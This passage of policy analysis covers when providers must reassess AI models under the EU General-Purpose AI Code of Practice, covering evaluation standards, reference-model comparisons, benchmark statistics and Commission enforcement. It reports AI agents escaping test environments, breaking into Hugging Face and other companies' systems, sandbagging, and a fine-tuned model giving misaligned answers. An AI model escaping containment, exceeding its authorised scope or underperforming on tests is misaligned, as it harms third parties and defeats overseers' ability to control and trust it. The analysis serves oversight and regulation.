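The provider must also search for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy or democratic processes. For each risk, it describes how the harm could happen and runs state-of-the-art evaluations. These may include question sets, practical tasks and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. The provider must also do open-ended testing, because an update may change the model in ways that no existing test covers.

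### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3 sets three standards for the results:

- **Internal validity** means that a result is accurate within the test. The provider can show this with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the training data contains no test questions. If an update's training data includes old test questions, the score can rise although the model is no more capable.
- **External validity** means that a result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A model that solves isolated hacking puzzles may still fail against a well-defended company network.
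- **Reproducibility** means that other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The provider also has to find out what the model can do at its best, which the Code calls elicitation. It might write better prompts, add tools, fine-tune the model or allow more compute for each answer. At a minimum, the provider must match the skill of people who might misuse the model and the way it expects customers to use the model. If it plans to sell the update with a tool that runs code, it can't rely on tests done without that tool.

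The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight developers do in practice. Its examples include cyber tests with flexible limits on how long the model can work, and tests that give the model five attempts at each task. Elicitation must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it detects that it is being tested.

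Safeguards can hide capabilities too. When a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers can't tell whether it could have. They therefore need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that developers have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which draws on testing by the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends giving outside evaluators a helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning.

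The provider must then test the safeguards against attacks, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round them) and fine-tuning meant to remove them. The depth of this testing depends on how much the provider relies on the safeguards. If even the helpful-only version can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the filters for that risk matter less. If it can, the provider's case for releasing the model may depend entirely on those filters.

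The Model Report sent to the AI Office must include all results relevant to understanding the risks, a description of the elicitation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with those of the fully elicited model.

### Outside evaluators and the time they need

Under Appendix 3.5, both the provider's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. An ordinary fee probably doesn't create such dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer might not meet this requirement.

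A provider can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and still can't find qualified ones. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. After release, it must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

Both internal and outside teams need enough time, computing power and information. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including design, debugging, running the tests and analysis. Rerunning an established test may take less time, because the appropriate period depends partly on how new the method is. Finding evaluators can add to the delay. If a provider holds a public call for 20 business days and then tests for another 20, the process takes about eight weeks. A provider that updates its models often would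 save time by keeping evaluators under a standing agreement.

### Reusing parts of an earlier assessment

Measure 1.2 allows a provider to reuse parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" that are still appropriate. This is straightforward when a provider updates its own model, because the updated version is legally the same model. A model from a new pre-training run has no previous assessments. Strictly, the same is true of a model whose outside modifier has become its provider. A recital has broader wording that isn't limited to the same model, so these providers could probably still reuse some general work, such as research on how attackers obtain dangerous materials.

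The Code doesn't list the parts that survive a particular change. The table gives a plausible reading.

| Part of the earlier assessment | Probably still appropriate if | Probably needs new work if |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of how harm could happen | The model keeps the same tools and uses | The model can now act on outside computers |
| General research on the risk | It is recent and doesn't depend on the model | Attackers have adopted new methods |
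| Capability tests | The change has no plausible effect on the capability | Further training covered related skills |
| Tests of safeguards | The weights, safeguards and access are unchanged | Further training could have changed how often the model refuses |
| Outside evaluation | The evaluators' findings still describe the model | The update undermines those findings |

A provider can check some of these assumptions with short tests. For example, if it believes that training on software engineering left the model's knowledge of biology unchanged, it can test that knowledge before reusing the old analysis. An unexpected rise in the score would be a reason to repeat the full evaluation for biological risk.

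### What a similarly safe model no longer needs

Appendix 2 also allows a reduced evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The provider applies the test to each risk separately, so an update might qualify for biological risks but not for cyber offence.

| Duty | If the model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Not required for that risk |
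| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| Periodic report every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Not required, presumably if the model qualifies for every risk |
| Internal evaluation | Still required, with reuse where appropriate |
| Model Report to the AI Office | Still required, and must justify the comparison |
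| Monitoring and incident reporting | Still required |

The row on internal evaluation is an inference. Appendix 2 mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment without listing them, but the only explicit exemption from the evaluation standards is for outside evaluation.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exemption from outside evaluation as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". This wording is stricter than the Code, which lets the provider decide for itself whether the model is comparably safe.

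### Which models can serve as a reference

A safe reference model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- **Track record.** It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- **Visibility.** The provider knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models.
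- **No contrary evidence.** The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

Under the date rule, an older model can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. The Code doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a model already in wide use has a record that others can examine. But that record is weak evidence about rare disasters, so the Code has to rely heavily on the condition on contrary evidence to exclude unsafe older models.

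An outside company that becomes the provider of a modified model would want to use the original as its reference. Under the Code, a company is assumed to have visibility into another developer's model only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Downloading an open model's weights doesn't necessarily provide the rest, such as details of the training data. Original providers will therefore usually find the reduction easier to use.

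### How the provider compares the two models

The new model must also meet three conditions:

- **Scenarios.** After identifying the risks, the provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- **Scores.** On relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks (standard tests), all of the new model's scores are "lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
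- **Other differences.** The provider knows of no change, for example in the model's design, tools or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect an increase.

Good scores alone therefore aren't enough. A version that performs identically on every benchmark but has weaker safeguards would fail the last condition.

The benchmarks must also follow Measure 3.2, and therefore Appendix 3. The quick tests at trigger points don't have to meet these standards, so a provider can't simply use their scores to claim an exemption. The provider should put the same effort into eliciting each model's capabilities. Otherwise the new model might score lower only because the prompts and tools suited the reference model better.

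### Comparing an update with the version it replaces

The Code's glossary suggests that the old version of a model can serve as a reference for the new one, even though the guidelines treat a provider's update as the same model. When the Code compares different models, "model" means "a single model version".

The glossary refers to *different* models, but it puts "models" in quotation marks and defines the word as a version. This suggests that two versions can count as different for this purpose, even if they are legally the same model. The reduction also makes more sense on this reading, because the provider usually understands the previous version best, and the danger of an update doesn't depend on whether it is legally a new model.

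Under the same rule, if the provider sells the update both as a chatbot and as an agent that can run code, showing that the chatbot is similarly safe doesn't cover the agent. The rule also affects models from before July 2025. A version released in March 2025 meets the date condition, but an update released in 2026 doesn't, even though the guidelines treat both as one model. The update could become a reference only after its own full assessment.

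Comparing each update only with the previous version could hide a large change. If each of five updates scores 2 percentage points higher than the version before it, and the provider considers each gain harmless, the last version will score 10 points higher than the original. The Code doesn't prevent this, because a similarly safe version can become a reference after a full assessment. A careful provider would therefore also compare each update with the last version that outside evaluators tested.

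### What a test with 200 items can show

Suppose a provider gives two versions the same 200 hacking tasks. The old version completes 80, or 40%, and the updated version completes 92, or 46%. If the provider treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the observed 6-point difference is only 1.2 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 16, so the test is too imprecise to distinguish a real gain from noise.

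Applying "lower than or equal to" strictly wouldn't solve the problem. If the two versions were equally capable, the new one would still score higher on any given benchmark about half the time. The condition applies to all the benchmarks, so an equally capable version would pass five independent ones less than 5% of the time. But a version that was truly 6 points better would score no higher than the old one on this test more than 10% of the time.

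Ignoring every difference within the ordinary margin of error would be worse, because it would reward imprecise testing. With only 50 tasks, the standard error is about 10 points, so even a 15-point gain could be dismissed as noise. The Code avoids this by requiring a negligible margin of error. It also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement errors.

### How large the safety margin should be

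A sound method is to decide in advance how large a gain would be harmless, then accept the comparison only if the test can rule out a larger gain. Medical researchers do something similar in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an existing one.

The table shows the largest true gain that would still be plausible if both versions scored exactly 40%, based on a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

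| Number of tasks | Standard error of the difference | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.8 points | 16 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 8 points |
| 500 | 3.1 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

If the provider considers gains of up to 5 points harmless, identical scores on 200 tasks wouldn't be enough to rule out a larger gain. The updated version would have to score about 3 points lower than the old one. With roughly 1,200 tasks, a version whose capabilities hadn't changed would pass this test about 80% of the time. Many providers may not have that many tasks, because realistic ones are expensive to write and run.

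Comparing the versions task by task can give more information from the same 200 tasks. Suppose both versions complete 72 of them, only the updated version completes another 20, and only the old version completes another 8. The scores are still 46% and 40%, but the standard error falls to about 2.6 points, and the gain is probably real. If instead both versions completed 42 tasks, only the updated version completed another 50, and only the old version completed another 38, the scores would be the same, but the standard error would be about 4.7 points and the result would again be inconclusive.

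Statistics can't determine how much gain is harmless. In the earlier hacking example, the provider's justification would no longer hold if the model scored above 45%. That leaves room for a modest gain if the reference version scored 30%, but very little if it scored 42%.

### When the reference model loses its status

If new evidence shows that a reference model isn't safe, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference or carry out all the duties it skipped for the model that depended on the old one.

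The six-month deadline applies only to the skipped duties. It would seem long for dealing with safety risks, because a model that resembles an unsafe model may be unsafe too. The glossary's definition of a "similar model" includes safe reference models, so a serious incident involving the reference model can also require a new assessment of the model compared with it. As after any other incident, the provider can't keep offering a model with unacceptable risks in the meantime.

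The Code sets no deadline when the comparison fails for another reason, such as when new tests show that the updated version is much more capable than its reference model. On a plain reading, the exemptions end as soon as the model no longer meets the conditions.

### How a company might write the rules down

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could turn the Code into a company policy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the draft for an imaginary company and updated it in August and November 2025. METR warns that it doesn't consider the November version state of the art or believe that this version reduces risks to acceptable levels.

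The imaginary company runs quick tests whenever effective compute (generally, training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before it gives the model new tools. An update using 40% of the original compute wouldn't normally double effective compute, but the post-training rule would still cover it. In the August version, METR has the company start with automated screening, move to more intensive tests if there are signs of concern, and reuse parts of earlier evaluations where appropriate. On agentic tasks, testers let the model work until its performance levels off or the cost matches that of a skilled person.

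The sample's conditions for similarly safe models closely follow the Code, but METR changed what happens when a model meets them. The August version listed lighter-touch evaluation among the reductions available to a qualifying model, while the November version still requires the company to do that evaluation. The November version also fills the gap about failed comparisons by returning the model to the full rules if it stops qualifying for a reason unrelated to the reference model's status.

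In both versions, a company commits to full assessments only for risks where the model is *not* similarly safe. This implies a wider exemption than the Code clearly provides, so a company that copied the sentence could skip internal evaluations that it is still required to do.

An earlier METR sample, based on the Code's third draft, had a separate heading for "safely derived models". The final Code has no such category, so a provider has to assess its updates under the general comparison.

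The sample also repeats the phrase "negligible margin of error" without giving a number. A company could make the rule testable by naming the benchmarks, the reference version and the largest gain it would accept. For example, it might promise to compare every update with the version that outside evaluators last tested. It might also promise to claim an exemption for cyber offence only if it can rule out a gain of more than 5 points with 95% confidence.

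## How developers apply these duties and how the Commission supervises them

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had sent developers several rounds of questions about safety but had not announced a fine or a formal case.

### Who has signed the Safety and Security chapter

In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has therefore accepted the Code's rules on reassessment, but must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

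Many of these companies probably don't need the Safety and Security chapter yet, because it applies only to models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

Meta is the best-known developer missing from the code of practice's list of signatories. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign, and the company was still not on the list a year later. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on it either.

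The European Commission has promised that its enforcement for Signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi expected Signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

### What Meta has to show instead

If Meta releases a model with systemic risk in the EU, Article 55 applies to it just as it does to OpenAI or Google. Meta doesn't have to write a Model Report, but it must still convince the Commission that its evaluations and risk assessment are adequate.

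In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company that does not follow the Code of Practice compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. It expects to need more detail from these companies about modifications throughout a model's lifecycle.

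Suppose Meta post-trains a released model again and decides not to repeat its tests for cyberattacks. A Signatory could defend the same decision by showing that none of the conditions in its Model Report had occurred. Meta would instead have to explain its own rule for deciding when a test is out of date and show that it had followed it. It could choose a stricter or simpler rule than the Code's, such as repeating every test before every release. A looser rule would be hard to defend, because the Commission has already accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply and would naturally compare Meta's rule with it.

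### Developers' own triggers for new tests

The largest developers had policies on when to test again before the Code existed, and the early ones contained numbers. They were based on effective compute:

- **Anthropic's** first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.
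- **OpenAI's** first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for them whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough.
- **Google DeepMind's** first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for them after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind dropped both of its figures in February 2025, and OpenAI dropped its doubling rule in April 2025. OpenAI's revised framework relied on the type of release. It covered every new frontier model, any incremental update that brought an unexpectedly significant gain in capability, and big changes in how people could use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights.

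Anthropic kept its fourfold compute threshold for longer. Its October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one comprehensively assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by tests in risky areas, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around what it calls Risk Reports.

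Anthropic applied the older rule to a small update when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. It concluded that the model met neither condition compared with Claude Opus 4, released less than three months earlier. Its policy therefore didn't require a comprehensive assessment, but Anthropic chose to run some of the tests anyway and published the results.

The Code would require Anthropic to examine the same update differently, because an update can undermine the case for accepting a model's risks even if it falls far short of a fourfold increase. For example, it might make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests. But Anthropic's voluntary tests are close to what the Code calls lighter-touch evaluations, and they could have provided the evidence that the old assessment still held.

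Published policies are harder for outsiders to apply now that they rely less on numbers. Anyone who could estimate a model's effective compute could check whether it had doubled, but only the developer knows which capability gains it expected. The Framework that a Signatory sends to the AI Office may set out more precise trigger points than its public policy does.

A developer can also decide that an update isn't fit for release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. The Code relies on developers to make such decisions themselves. A Signatory that shelves a release still has responsibilities if its staff keep using the model, because the Code also covers internal use.

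### The Hugging Face breach, and a reassessment without new training

The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment in July 2026. One of them was Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

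ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents were involved. An agent here is a running copy of a model that pursues a task with tools. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages on their own forum, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

Nobody had to retrain either model for the breach to make an old assessment out of date. Serious incidents are one of the Code's grounds for updating a Model Report, and this one could have undermined several parts of a typical justification:

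- **Capabilities.** A company may have measured hacking skill by giving one agent one task at a time. Hundreds of agents that share what they find might achieve much more.
- **Propensities.** The agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. An assessment that assumed the model would stay within its task would need revising.
- **Safeguards.** If the company argued that its test environments would contain a misbehaving model, that argument has failed at least once.
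- **Monitoring.** Virkkunen told ECO that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can't rely on noticing problems quickly if it missed this one.

A reassessment would therefore focus on cyber offence and loss of control. The provider could probably reuse its analysis of biological weapons, since the breach revealed nothing about the model's capabilities in biology.

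OpenAI could argue that the breach is evidence only about its laboratory, but that would not justify skipping the reassessment, because the Code requires a provider to consider versions with few or no safeguards, and customers can also run many agents at once. Developers often test models with safeguards switched off and with tools that ordinary customers don't have, so a model that escapes under those conditions may be safe in a chatbot. That might be a good reason to keep the product on sale during the reassessment.

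Stronger test environments would make another escape from the laboratory less likely, but the company would still need to find out whether the released version tends to exceed its instructions when given similar tools.

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Google Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies by finding information online and guessing credentials. The model had treated these systems as within the scope of its test.

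The Code's ground about incidents also covers incidents involving similar models, so a Signatory whose own agents have never escaped may still need to check whether its models would escape in a comparable test.

### Whether anyone has updated a Model Report

No update to a Model Report is publicly known, for this incident or any other. Some may exist, because Signatories send these reports to the AI Office and have only a limited duty to publish summaries.

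In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An updated Model Report should contain much of this information, so the Commission may have asked because it lacked complete updates. The companies might not have finished their updates or might have decided that they didn't need any, or the AI Office might have received updates and found them incomplete.

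More than three months had passed since the Hugging Face breach. That seems a long time to reassess a model still on sale, but a company that had to design new tests for hundreds of cooperating agents could argue that it was still within the "reasonable time" the Code allows.

### What the Commission can do

Four articles of the Act contain the Commission's main powers over providers of general-purpose models. The last column gives one way the Commission could use each power when a provider has changed its model.

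| Power | When the Commission can use it | Possible use after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Art. 91) | To check compliance | Ask for test results and the reasons for not repeating other tests |
| Evaluate the model itself (Art. 92) | If the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Run the same tests on the old and new versions |
| Request corrective measures (Art. 93) | Where necessary and appropriate | Ask for stronger safeguards, or for the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
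| Impose fines (Art. 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Fine a provider that relied on an evaluation it should have known was out of date |

For models with systemic risk, the Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 93 only after its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It therefore can't use this power to demand a new safeguard just because it disagrees with a Model Report. It could, however, begin a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

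To evaluate a model under Article 92, the Commission needs access to it through an API or other technical means, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A special alert from the scientific panel is one reason to begin one. The Act doesn't require the Commission to wait for an update or an incident.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request for information during an investigation, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists as separate grounds.

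A Signatory that fails to update its Model Report hasn't automatically broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the company breached Article 55, for example by no longer assessing the risks of the model it was actually selling. A missing update would be strong evidence of this, especially if one of the conditions the company had listed in advance had occurred.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

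The Commission had little direct access to the most advanced models before its powers began. By May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Only the British AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly by then.

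The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, probably on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on the requests on 26 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, also says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

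The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The last two are closely connected to reassessment. According to TVN24, Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations. Nobody has published the questions, so it isn't clear whether the AI Office asked how companies decide that an update needs new tests.

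The requests didn't go to every provider. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarised in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November, it sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which ones had affected Europe and how the companies had corrected their practices.

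Virkkunen confirmed to ECO that both companies had filed incident reports. But she complained that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

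### Whether the Act covers a failed test

A formal case over the breaches would have to deal with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act's scope.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a different view, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase but considers the Act applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Separately, Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

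The official's argument has some support in the text, because Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately conducts outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit it well. The outcome may also depend on whether the model had already been released. The exemption covers testing before release, so it would be much harder to invoke for a flagship model already on sale in the EU.

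The exemption matters less for reassessment than for fines. Even if the Commission can't punish a company for what happened in an exempt research test, the company must still consider the results when it assesses the risks of the same model or a similar one that it has on the market.

### What outsiders cannot check

The published documents show roughly how a developer decides when to test again, but the Code's most detailed evidence goes to the AI Office. A customer or researcher usually can't find out:

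- where a provider has set its trigger points, or whether it tested the model at each of them;
- which conditions it listed in advance as ending its justification;
- why it considered a particular update immaterial;
- which older version it used to show that an update was similarly safe.

Suppose a provider reports that an update raised its model's hacking score from 31% to 44%. An outsider who doesn't know the limit set in the Model Report can't tell whether the provider had to reassess the model before release. It should have done so if the limit was 40%, but may have been entitled to keep its old assessment if the limit was 45%.

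There are good reasons to keep parts of a full assessment report secret, since it may describe how testers got round a model's safeguards or which dangerous tasks the model nearly completed. Those reasons don't apply to the date of the last full assessment or the version it covered, which a provider could publish without helping an attacker.

One difficulty for the AI Office is that much of its information comes from the companies it supervises. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued in an open letter that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to independently verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

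The Commission has started to build that capacity by setting up secure environments in which it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the technology site Heise. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission also asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. If these plans work, the AI Office could test an updated model whose provider claims that nothing important has changed.

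Outsiders can also give the AI Office evidence. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. Article 89 gives these companies the right to complain that a provider has broken the rules. A company might notice, for example, that an updated model helps with requests the previous version refused. The company couldn't tell whether the provider had reassessed the model, but the AI Office could find out by requesting the Model Report's test results.

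## Does the compute share track changes in capability and risk?

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models apply to providers, so they cover an outside company that modifies a model only if it becomes a provider. That depends mainly on the one-third compute criterion. The Commission expects modifications above one third to change a model significantly, and it excludes nearly all smaller ones. But a small modification might make a model much more dangerous, and a large one might hardly change it. There is plenty of evidence that small modifications can have large effects, but much less that large ones can change little.

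### Large gains from cheap training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such effects in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted published results for techniques that improve a finished model into "compute-equivalent gains", and ran no experiments of their own. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

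For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the pre-training compute. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had used roughly 20 times as much training compute, on tests of maths, factual knowledge and dates. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

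| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and maths data | About 5 in science and technical subjects, over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |
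| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent that learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |

The most compute-intensive technique in the survey used about 10% of the original compute, so none would have met the one-third criterion. But the gains apply to particular tests, whereas extra pre-training tends to improve a model more broadly. Davidson and colleagues also have little confidence in any single estimate, and many of the models are from the GPT-3 era.

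A more recent example used far less compute. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Together with a method for controlling how long the model thinks, this let it beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition maths. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). At the Commission's 50% utilisation, that is:

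16 × 1,560 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

Alibaba has said it trained the Qwen2.5 family on 18 trillion tokens. If that figure holds for the original model, its training used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification used about 0.0004% of that, roughly 1/90,000 of the threshold.

These studies show that a small modification can improve a model a great deal, but they don't show that this is typical. Researchers tend to publish techniques that work, and most companies that fine-tune a model to write in their house style probably change very little. Better maths scores also don't make a model a systemic risk. The Commission's expectation could still be right for most modifications but wrong for the few that matter most.

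### Equal compute with different effects

The compute share also leaves out what a company trained the model on. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) compared matched fine-tuning runs on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. One run used problems that the model could solve only when it had longer to reason, and the other used problems that it could already solve. Both versions were then tested on separate problems that the original model had failed when it had little time to reason. The first version solved 45.3% of them and the second solved 40.6%, a modest difference that compute can't explain.

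The choice of data can have a much larger effect on a model's propensities. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant inserting security flaws into code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans.

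"Emergent Misalignment" reports that a model became broadly misaligned after it was fine-tuned on insecure code. Another version was trained on similar code, but the users in its training data had asked for the code for a computer security class, and it did not become broadly misaligned. The two runs used about the same amount of compute, so a rule based on compute, such as the one-third criterion, would treat them identically.

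OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute. But if the model was trained on 5 trillion tokens and each of the 6,000 examples had 1,000 tokens, the modification's compute share was about 0.0001%. The experiment doesn't show how such a model would behave in real use, and the effect was weaker in most other models. Still, an assessor who had tested only the original model would have had little reason to expect the effect.

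Even repeating the same training can give a different result. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which concerns small fine-tunes, argues that test results for one version don't describe the next version made with the same recipe. Light fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's safeguards, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025).

### Gains without any training

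The compute share is zero if nobody trains the model, however much its performance improves. The table above includes two examples from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning and agents. A third is putting a few solved problems in the prompt, which gave a compute-equivalent gain of over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, though less on other tests. These methods use more compute per answer but none for training.

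Muennighoff and colleagues also improved their model without further training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. This is a gain of about two problems out of 30, which is weak evidence on its own.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that every compute threshold it reviews applies to training and that none imposes duties based on inference compute. The EU's threshold for systemic risk does leave out inference compute, but the Code takes it into account, for example as a possible reason to update a Model Report. The omission from the threshold therefore matters mainly for outside companies.

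A company might choose a method because it avoids training. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes this incentive under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. A company could adapt a model through prompts instead of fine-tuning, and argue that it hadn't made a substantial modification, even if the effect was the same as fine-tuning. The one-third criterion creates a similar incentive, but only for the few companies that would otherwise come close to the threshold.

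### Large modifications that change little

A company that continues ordinary pre-training for another third of the original compute raises the total to four thirds of the original, which is a gain of at most about 1.33 on the scale Davidson and colleagues used. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5 on their own tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because extra pre-training improves more skills at once. But given the size of the gap, one third seems an odd place to expect a significant change, at least when the new data resembles the old.

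*Scale or Reason?* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that compute can rise much faster than performance. It compares training on full reasoning with training on ordinary short answers. The reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times as long and took correspondingly more compute to train on, while the benefit varied widely between tasks. Where reasoning helped, a mixture with only 25–50% reasoning data gave most of the improvement, so a company that used reasoning data throughout could use far more compute for a small additional gain.

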